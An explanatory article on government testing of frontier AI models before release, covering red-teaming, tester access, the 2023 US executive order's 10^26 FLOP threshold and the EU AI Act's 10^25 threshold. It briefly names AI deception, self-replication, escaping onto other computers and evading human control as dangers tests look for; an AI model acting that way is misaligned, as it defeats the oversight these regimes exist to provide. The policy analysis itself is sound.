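# Government testing of the largest AI models before release, and where to set the threshold

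## What testing before release means, and why size is used to decide who is tested

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to users. The debate is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test these models themselves, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some of them by agreement with the companies. Since 2023 lawmakers, officials and the companies have argued over whether to go further and have a public authority, or an independent body it recognises, test the most powerful models before release. They also disagree on what rule should decide which models those are. Regulators have mostly started with size, measured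 by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

### What a test examines, and who runs it

Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They test safeguards, usually by playing the attacker and trying to get past the model's refusals, which is called red-teaming. They also study behaviour, for instance whether a model tends to deceive the people it works for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most of the work went into capabilities, a growing share into behaviour, and comparatively little into safeguards or companies' risk management.

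How much a test can find depends on the tester's access. A tester with black-box access sends the model questions and reads the answers, as any customer can. Grey-box and white-box access also let the tester see some or all of the model's internal workings, its hidden reasoning and the company's own documents. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues wrote. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that this is too little for many rigorous audits. Developers decide who gets access and on what terms, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

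Developers, private evaluators and government bodies can all run the tests. The developer knows the model best. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of governance proposals, reports that some developers say this lets them draw out a model's full abilities, which an outsider would underestimate. The review also notes that developers have a stake in the results. Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work with the developer's permission. So far, government testers do too, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, both institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

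The mildest outcome of a test is a report, published or private. A stronger one is delay. Under the US executive order of June 2026, developers who choose to take part give the government up to 30 days with certain models before selected partners receive them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The strongest is a block. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, has proposed that a government agency be able to seek fines, bans on further releases until the developer corrects a violation, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this with a proposal in the same month from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for an evaluator that could not block anything.

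### The case for a public role

The argument for testing before release starts with who bears the harm. If a model helps somebody spread a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers, most of the victims will be people who never bought or used it, while the developer receives the income from releasing it. A company weighing only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a US approval scheme, treats this as a market failure that can be corrected mainly through direct regulation.

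Outsiders are also badly placed to object, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would only partly help, since some details are legitimately secret and many others need an expert to interpret them. A customer, insurer or legislator then has to rely on the company's word. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, makes the stronger claim that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they picked. This overlooks AISI and CAISI, though they too test only the models that developers agree to show them.

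Competition also discourages thorough testing, because a developer that spends an extra month on tests releases its model a month later than a rival that does not. *Certified Safe* cites a *Washington Post* report from July 2024 in which OpenAI employees described pressure on the safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. Voluntary testing does not relieve this pressure and may penalise the companies that volunteer. A rule that binds every frontier developer removes the advantage of skipping tests.

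The last part of the argument is that some tests require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, a tester has to know what works, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The June 2026 order accordingly has the National Security Agency (NSA) measure cyber capabilities using a classified benchmark. However, *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a finding that national institutes may be able to run tests needing high clearance and deep access only on models from their own jurisdiction.

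Harm to outsiders, hidden evidence and haste are reasons for an independent tester and a binding rule, but they do not require the tester to be a civil servant. Only the classified material comes close to requiring that, so much of the literature divides the work between public and private bodies. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries by who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For radio devices in telecommunications, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the state only checks the firms. Public bodies did more where harm to third parties could be severe, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was costly, and the information was sensitive. All four conditions apply strongly to frontier AI, so Stein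 and colleagues would give public bodies a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals. They would leave black-box tests and audits of company governance largely to a supervised private market. Their study did not measure which division of work is most effective, so it is stronger evidence of what governments find workable than of what keeps people safe.

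Brundage and colleagues lean further towards private testers, with the state setting standards, accrediting the testers and punishing negligence. They base the model on financial auditing, but acknowledge that auditors missed or ignored fraud at Enron and Wirecard, and that dependence on a few large clients is a persistent weakness of the profession. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) offers a partial remedy by making companies pay for the evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator.

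### Aircraft, drugs and the missing pass mark

Supporters of mandatory testing often point out that it is common in other industries. In 2024, Anthropic cited food, medicine, cars and aerospace as examples. The two closest precedents are aircraft certification and drug approval. Both are forms of what *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation, in which a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has seen experiments that demonstrate its safety and approved it.

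An aircraft maker brings a design to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two agree on a set of prototype tests meant to show that the aircraft meets federal rules. The tests start on the ground, under heavy loads and extreme conditions, and then move to flight. Once the FAA has verified the results, the company may build and sell that design. A drug company first studies dose and toxicity, then runs several phases of clinical trials with thousands of patients. It then submits all its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a team of reviewers has six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. Both agencies keep monitoring the product after approval.

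In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of the antibiotic sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence that drugs were safe before they were sold. In aviation, by contrast, Brundage and colleagues note that industry leaders championed the federal law of 1926 because they thought flying would never reach its commercial potential without safety standards. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, in a system with more than ten million flights a year. But the same system approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a warning about leaving too much certification to the manufacturer.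 Any AI scheme will face the temptation to rely on developers in the same way, since they have most of the expertise.

Aircraft and blood-pressure drugs each have a specific purpose, so a regulator can list their conditions of use and test them under those conditions. The comparison fails for a general-purpose model, which writes code, answers medical questions and does whatever else its users think of. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay opposing drug-style approval, makes this its central technical point and questions what "proven safe" could mean for such a product. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, concedes much of this, listing among the main obstacles the difficulty of writing a complete set of requirements and of devising experiments that reliably show a model meets them.

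Aviation also has a numerical safety target. In the United States, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. No such figure exists for AI, and agreeing on one would not help much yet, because nobody can estimate the risk from a given model with anything like that precision.

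Two smaller differences between aircraft and AI models also matter in practice. An aircraft design stays fixed after approval, but developers keep changing a model and the software around it, so a test result can be out of date within weeks. A finished model can also be dangerous before its release, because thieves can steal it and its developer can use it internally, whereas an aircraft endangers nobody while it is still being designed. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that approval begin before training.

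Delaying a release for testing can also do harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the FDA first approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. It also notes that drugs take 10 to 15 years to reach approval, while AI models are released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. This is a strong argument against copying the FDA's system, but a weaker one against current AI proposals. Drug makers must prove that a drug is both safe and effective. No serious AI proposal requires proof that a model is useful, and most do not require testing of whether it is safe in general. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for FAA-style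 testing, with power to block or reverse a release, for only four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Testers can learn something useful about each of these without certifying everything else the model does.

Other industry leaders favour different precedents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers, and would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as his precedent.

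### Liability, skill and the abuse of power

One objection to required testing is that courts can deal with harmful models instead. Liability applies only to models that hurt someone, and no official has to predict anything. It works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm and a court can trace it. The disasters behind the testing debate may meet neither condition. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent an accident a hundred times worse than one that would bankrupt it. Insurance might have covered some of the damages, but Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI harms altogether. They add that courts have no settled standard of care for frontier AI, and that independent tests would give courts a record to judge by. On this view, a testing rule would make liability work better. Anthropic's framework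 keeps both, so a developer that complied with the rule could still be sued.

Another objection is that governments cannot test models well enough. The think tank AEI observed in May 2026 that developers with full access to their own models still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), and doubted that a government programme could certify safety any better. Amodei concedes more generally that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, also question whether CAISI has the resources to formally review every candidate, and mention a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models.

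Part of the reply is that governments can build skill by hiring staff and gaining practice. Stein and colleagues offer what they call a rough estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do. Governments can also license private testers, which Amodei would allow. AEI's point is a sound objection to any official who promises that a model is safe, but not to testing for a specific danger, because finding one is useful even if a clean result proves little.

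The most serious objection is that companies or politicians can misuse the government's power over releases. A regulator can fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and the largest of them may benefit from compliance costs that they can bear more easily than start-ups can. A 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI's tests are already not independent of industry influence. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. The institute cites China, where a light registration requirement became a licence that depends partly on ideology.

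American critics now have domestic examples. In 2026 the White House used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable model, and the company took it offline for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government published no standard for what makes a model too dangerous and no expert evaluation to justify the controls. The Federation of American Scientists sees a related flaw in the June order, which lets the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

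These facts support the fear of arbitrary power, but they are weaker support for having no testing law, because the government acted against Claude Fable without one. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued shortly before that refusing to set up a process leaves access and intervention to back channels, and that a government without rules will overreach in the first emergency. Cato dislikes drug-style approval but comes close to the same conclusion, and asks Congress for a statute with clear limits. Anthropic's framework lists some possible limits. The agency might have to go to court to impose a remedy. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own opinion of the danger. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. Each limit makes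 abuse harder and also slows the response to a real threat, though the framework would allow provisional orders when a catastrophe is imminent.

### Counting the arithmetic

A regulator that tests only some models needs a way to choose them. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and so completes about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

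For the language models in question, a standard approximation gives the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values in the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, typically a word or part of one, from which the model learns. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the next token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

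Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13), or 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, roughly what 200,000 A100 chips can perform in a week at full speed. This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but well under half the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the US executive order of October 2023. The model would therefore have been subject to special duties in Europe but not in the United States. The tenfold gap between the thresholds is smaller than it looks, because the largest training runs would cover it in some 20 months if training compute grows about fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate.

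A threshold based on training compute must specify which stages of training count. Developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text and other data, then use post-training to shape and extend what it can do. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. When they wrote, post-training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. It is also hard to track, because other companies often do some of it later. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, and a count of pretraining alone leaves those gains out. The recitals of the EU's law instead call for counting all the computation that goes into a model's abilities before release.

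### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it before release, so the regulator knows early which models are coming. The calculation costs almost nothing, and the companies that rent out computing power can help to confirm it without revealing how the model works. Because compute costs money, the rule also applies mainly to organisations that can afford to comply.

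Training compute is a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error, show that error has fallen as compute has increased. Models with lower error have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands. Developers also have a reason not to evade the rule by cutting compute, since staying under the threshold that way generally produces a weaker model. All of these are tendencies with exceptions, and better training methods have been weakening the link between compute and ability.

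A capability threshold is closer to what regulators care about. It covers models that tests show can do a specified dangerous thing, such as effectively helping a novice who is trying to make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability for this reason, as everything within a year of the best models on a broad set of benchmarks. But somebody must test a model to learn what it can do. A capability threshold can therefore decide what happens after a test, but it can't decide which models must be tested unless every developer runs at least a preliminary test.

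A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. The aviation and nuclear figures are examples. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cap how much a model may increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three but currently the least usable, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Society, ideally through its regulators, decides how much risk it will accept. Experts then map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and use the map to identify the capability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. The developer bases its decisions mainly on that capability threshold, which it can test.

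Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and that it should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch some harmless models, since the result is an unneeded round of tests. Missing a dangerous model is harder to repair, because a model below the threshold may get no official review before release.

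Setting the threshold therefore means choosing which error to risk, and Heim and Koessler think it will need to change over time. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because smaller models gain dangerous abilities. It could be raised if models above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many developers with modest means over it. As compute becomes a weaker guide to capability, they suggest supplementing it with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of people who use a model. Neither can replace compute as the first filter, because a regulator cannot know the number of users before release and gets the test results only after deciding whom to test.

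## The 2023 US executive order and the first compute threshold

### The calls for a licence

Licensing became a serious proposal in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, two months earlier. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any development "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results.

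Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that a commission has to license any new nuclear power station. The law firm Pillsbury listed him with the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a review like the FDA's before any system reached the general public. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and thought existing regulators could enforce them. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted this would work for a tool that can both write a joke and help with election fraud, but she could not picture how the licensing scheme would work either.

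Senator Jon Ossoff then asked Altman what such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest way to set the threshold would be by the amount of compute, and the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to set but more accurate, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. In either case, he did not want the law to hold back start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working on less capable models. He also told Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), not for what models could do in 2023.

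That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worked out the options in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons for acting before a model is in wide use: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models can spread quickly beyond their developer's control. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval. They also considered a licence to develop one, because a model can be dangerous even before release. This has some precedent, since experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may fly them.

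But Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other forms of regulation looked inadequate, and warned that it could burden existing systems out of proportion to their risks. In their view, governments first needed safety standards, ways to test models against them, and enough information to know what developers were building. The executive order that followed in October dealt mainly with getting that information.

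### What the order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still meets the definition.

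Officials could not apply such a capability threshold before testing, so the order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim ones until it did:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

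The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. By the approximation in the previous section, a model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The order does not explain the difference, but a specialised model can presumably become dangerous in its own subject with far less training than a general one needs. Specialised models fit poorly into the order's definition, which requires broad training data and a wide range of applications.

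The cluster threshold measures speed, so it is not comparable with the other two. About 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier would reach it. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs are less efficient. Its owner could therefore cross the model threshold within weeks, and officials would learn of that possibility from the cluster report before any training began. The order also required Commerce to draft rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models, with 10^26 operations again part of the interim test.

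A company above the model threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that process. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they were secured against theft, the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to improve those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

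Heim and Koessler include red-teaming among the order's requirements, but this is a generous reading, because the text required reports rather than tests. It arguably implied a duty to test once NIST's guidelines existed, but until then a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

The order also gave no official the power to approve a model, delay it or block its release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained the reasoning in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. BIS said that arms makers and cybersecurity firms would build these models into their products, so the government needed to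 know whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. It also had to prepare for enemies using them. This is a reasonable basis for asking companies questions, but a licence of the kind Altman had described would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress.

The order did not set a safety standard that models had to meet before release, although the White House sometimes described it as if it did. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), which quoted him, also reported that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so officials could not easily have compared different developers' results.

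### A number above the models of the day

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same figure in July, in an appendix on how a law might define frontier AI, but as an example rather than a definite recommendation. They estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone, so any company over the threshold could afford to comply. They also wanted a clear exemption below the threshold, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them.

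The case for setting the threshold above existing models depends on how dangerous those models are. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any general-purpose model yet had abilities dangerous enough to justify such regulation, but nobody could reliably predict which future model would. On that view, the uncertainty is mostly about models larger than those already in use. They discussed a rule covering only models expected to outperform the best ones already shown to be safe. But a new model can be smaller than a safe one and still be more dangerous, because of better data or a better algorithm. A regulator would have to judge which differences matter, often from information that developers keep secret. A fixed compute threshold spares the regulator that judgement, but it can still miss a smaller, more dangerous model.

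The threshold imposed very little burden at first. When BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024, it wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold "exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the model and cluster thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, about the working time of two or three full-time employees. The order is therefore good evidence that a rule can spare start-ups, but weaker evidence that a testing regime can, because companies only had to file reports.

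A high threshold also gives officials and companies time to prepare. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a threshold set at four times the current record will start to apply in about a year. Officials can use that time to hire staff and decide what to ask, and the new duties won't apply to products companies already sell.

The drawback was that the government learned little about the models people were using. GPT-4 and its competitors could remain below the threshold for as long as they were on the market, and their developers did not have to report test results for them. When the first reports on larger models came in, officials would have no compulsory reports on earlier ones to compare them with. If an existing model was more dangerous than its developer believed, the reporting duty would not have revealed it. The threshold rested on the assumption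 that current models were safe enough, which is one of the things testing is supposed to establish. The duty to report planned training partly made up for this by giving the government notice of the next generation before it existed.

A lower threshold would have added little burden, because the companies with models just below 10^26 were mostly the same rich companies that planned to exceed it, and many already had test results to send. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 covers such models. However, a lower threshold would have applied to smaller developers sooner.

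A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as new models improved on standard benchmarks, much as some dollar amounts in US law are adjusted for inflation. They also noted that someone could take an open-weight model below the threshold and train it further until its total training compute exceeded the threshold. They suggested that minimal requirements for releasing weights could apply to models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

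The order included neither device and left revisions to Commerce. BIS kept 10^26 in its 2024 proposal. It expected the number of companies above the threshold to grow and said future updates might limit that growth, which suggests it was considering raising the figure. A higher threshold would have kept the burden low, but it would also have exempted more models just as smaller ones were gaining the abilities that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

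### The survey, the proposed rule and the rescission

On 26 January 2024, BIS began a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The September proposal would have made reporting a quarterly duty. A company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

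The proposal also specified how to count operations. A multiplication combined with an addition would count as two. The total would include post-training as well as pretraining, unlike the count Heim and Koessler favoured. BIS raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

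In its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked BIS for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of red-team results, and for a confidential channel through which employees could report to the government. These suggestions address a basic weakness of the scheme, in which developers ran the tests and reported the results themselves. The Defense Production Act also permits inspections and sworn testimony, but the proposed rule relied on companies' written answers.

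A year after the order, the Department of Commerce announced that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. This shows that the government could make developers report, but not that the reports were accurate or useful. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot check which models the companies tested or what they found.

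Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting rule was still a proposal. The scheme had existed for less than 15 months, and BIS did not send out the survey until nearly three months in. Later that week a second Trump order described the Biden policy as an obstacle to American leadership in AI.

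Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a June 2026 essay, argues that the Trump administration had discarded a tool designed to reveal the kind of risks it was by then struggling to control. This criticism is partly fair, since regular reports might have given officials earlier warning and more practice in judging test results. But the reports would still have depended on what developers chose to test, and officials would have needed some other legal power to act on them. The voluntary order that Trump signed that month revived some of the tasks in Biden's order but, like Biden's, did not introduce licensing.

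States adopted the order's 10^26 threshold even after the order was rescinded. California's legislature had already used it in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and later laws in California, New York and Illinois included it. Biden's order had set the figure only until the Commerce Department defined something better, which the department was then supposed to keep up to date. The rescission ended that duty, and no federal agency had replaced the figure by the time the states adopted it.

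## The European Union's lower threshold and its power to designate models

The European Union wrote its compute threshold into a statute, which, unlike an executive order, a new president cannot revoke. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to the risk of their use. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties in that chapter began to apply a year later.

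The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was also below the training compute of the largest models of its day. By the time negotiators reached a final agreement in December 2023, Google had trained Gemini Ultra with about 5 x 10^25 FLOP, according to data in Kumar and Manning (2025), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The law therefore covers models of a size that people were already using, unlike the American order of 2023. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

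### When the law presumes "systemic risk"

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so that the law can apply before anyone has tested the model.

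Systemic risks are large-scale harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that this definition covers more than American state bills do. Those bills focus on mass-casualty weapons, serious crime, cyberattacks and usually loss of control, while the EU also includes dangers such as large-scale manipulation.

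A much lower threshold helps to decide which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that only transcribes speech or predicts the weather is outside the rules, however much compute was used to train it. The same reasoning would presumably exempt a model trained only on DNA, for which the American order had a special threshold.

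Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total at that stage. The notice must give the figure and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over.

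When a developer notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it believes a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. A developer can succeed by showing that its model is not among the most advanced at the time of notification. The Commission expects that standard to rise, and will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company that trains a model with 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP in 2028 might therefore have a good case, but it would still have to argue for an individual exception.

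The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, compute, and the types of input and output, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The annex also includes benchmark results and the model's reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

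Designation lets the EU cover smaller models that efficiency gains have made as capable as larger ones, a problem the American order left to future revisions. But a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 operations generally has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model itself, perhaps only after many people are using it. The Commission can therefore use designation to choose models for testing before release only if officials already have a reason to look.

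Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold, or to add benchmarks and other indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the statute. The threshold has not changed so far. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text dated 30 July, still gives 10^25.

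### Counting to 10^25

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's compute total includes pretraining, post-training and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without generating the rest. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pretraining.

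The main exclusions are:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests of the finished model, including red-teaming
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during post-training

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The developer then uses an existing model with 400 billion parameters to write 3 trillion tokens of practice problems, and keeps a tenth of them for further training. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6.

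| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 x (2 x 10^11) x (7 x 10^12) | 8.4 x 10^24 |
| Writing the practice problems | 2 x (4 x 10^11) x (3 x 10^12) | 2.4 x 10^24 |
| Training on the tenth it keeps | 6 x (2 x 10^11) x (3 x 10^11) | 0.4 x 10^24 |
| Total | | 11.2 x 10^24 |

The total is about 1.1 x 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. If it could leave out the discarded problems, the total would be 9 x 10^24 and it would not have to. The exclusion for parent models has an even larger effect. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the total in the table, and none of it counts towards the smaller model. A developer can therefore pass on part of what a very large model has learned to a new model while keeping the new model's total near or below the threshold.

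The count is also approximate. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. The developer in the example could report 9 x 10^24, which is below the threshold, and still be within that margin. This is tolerable for a first filter, especially since companies have to document their assumptions, but it means there is little point in disputing small differences.

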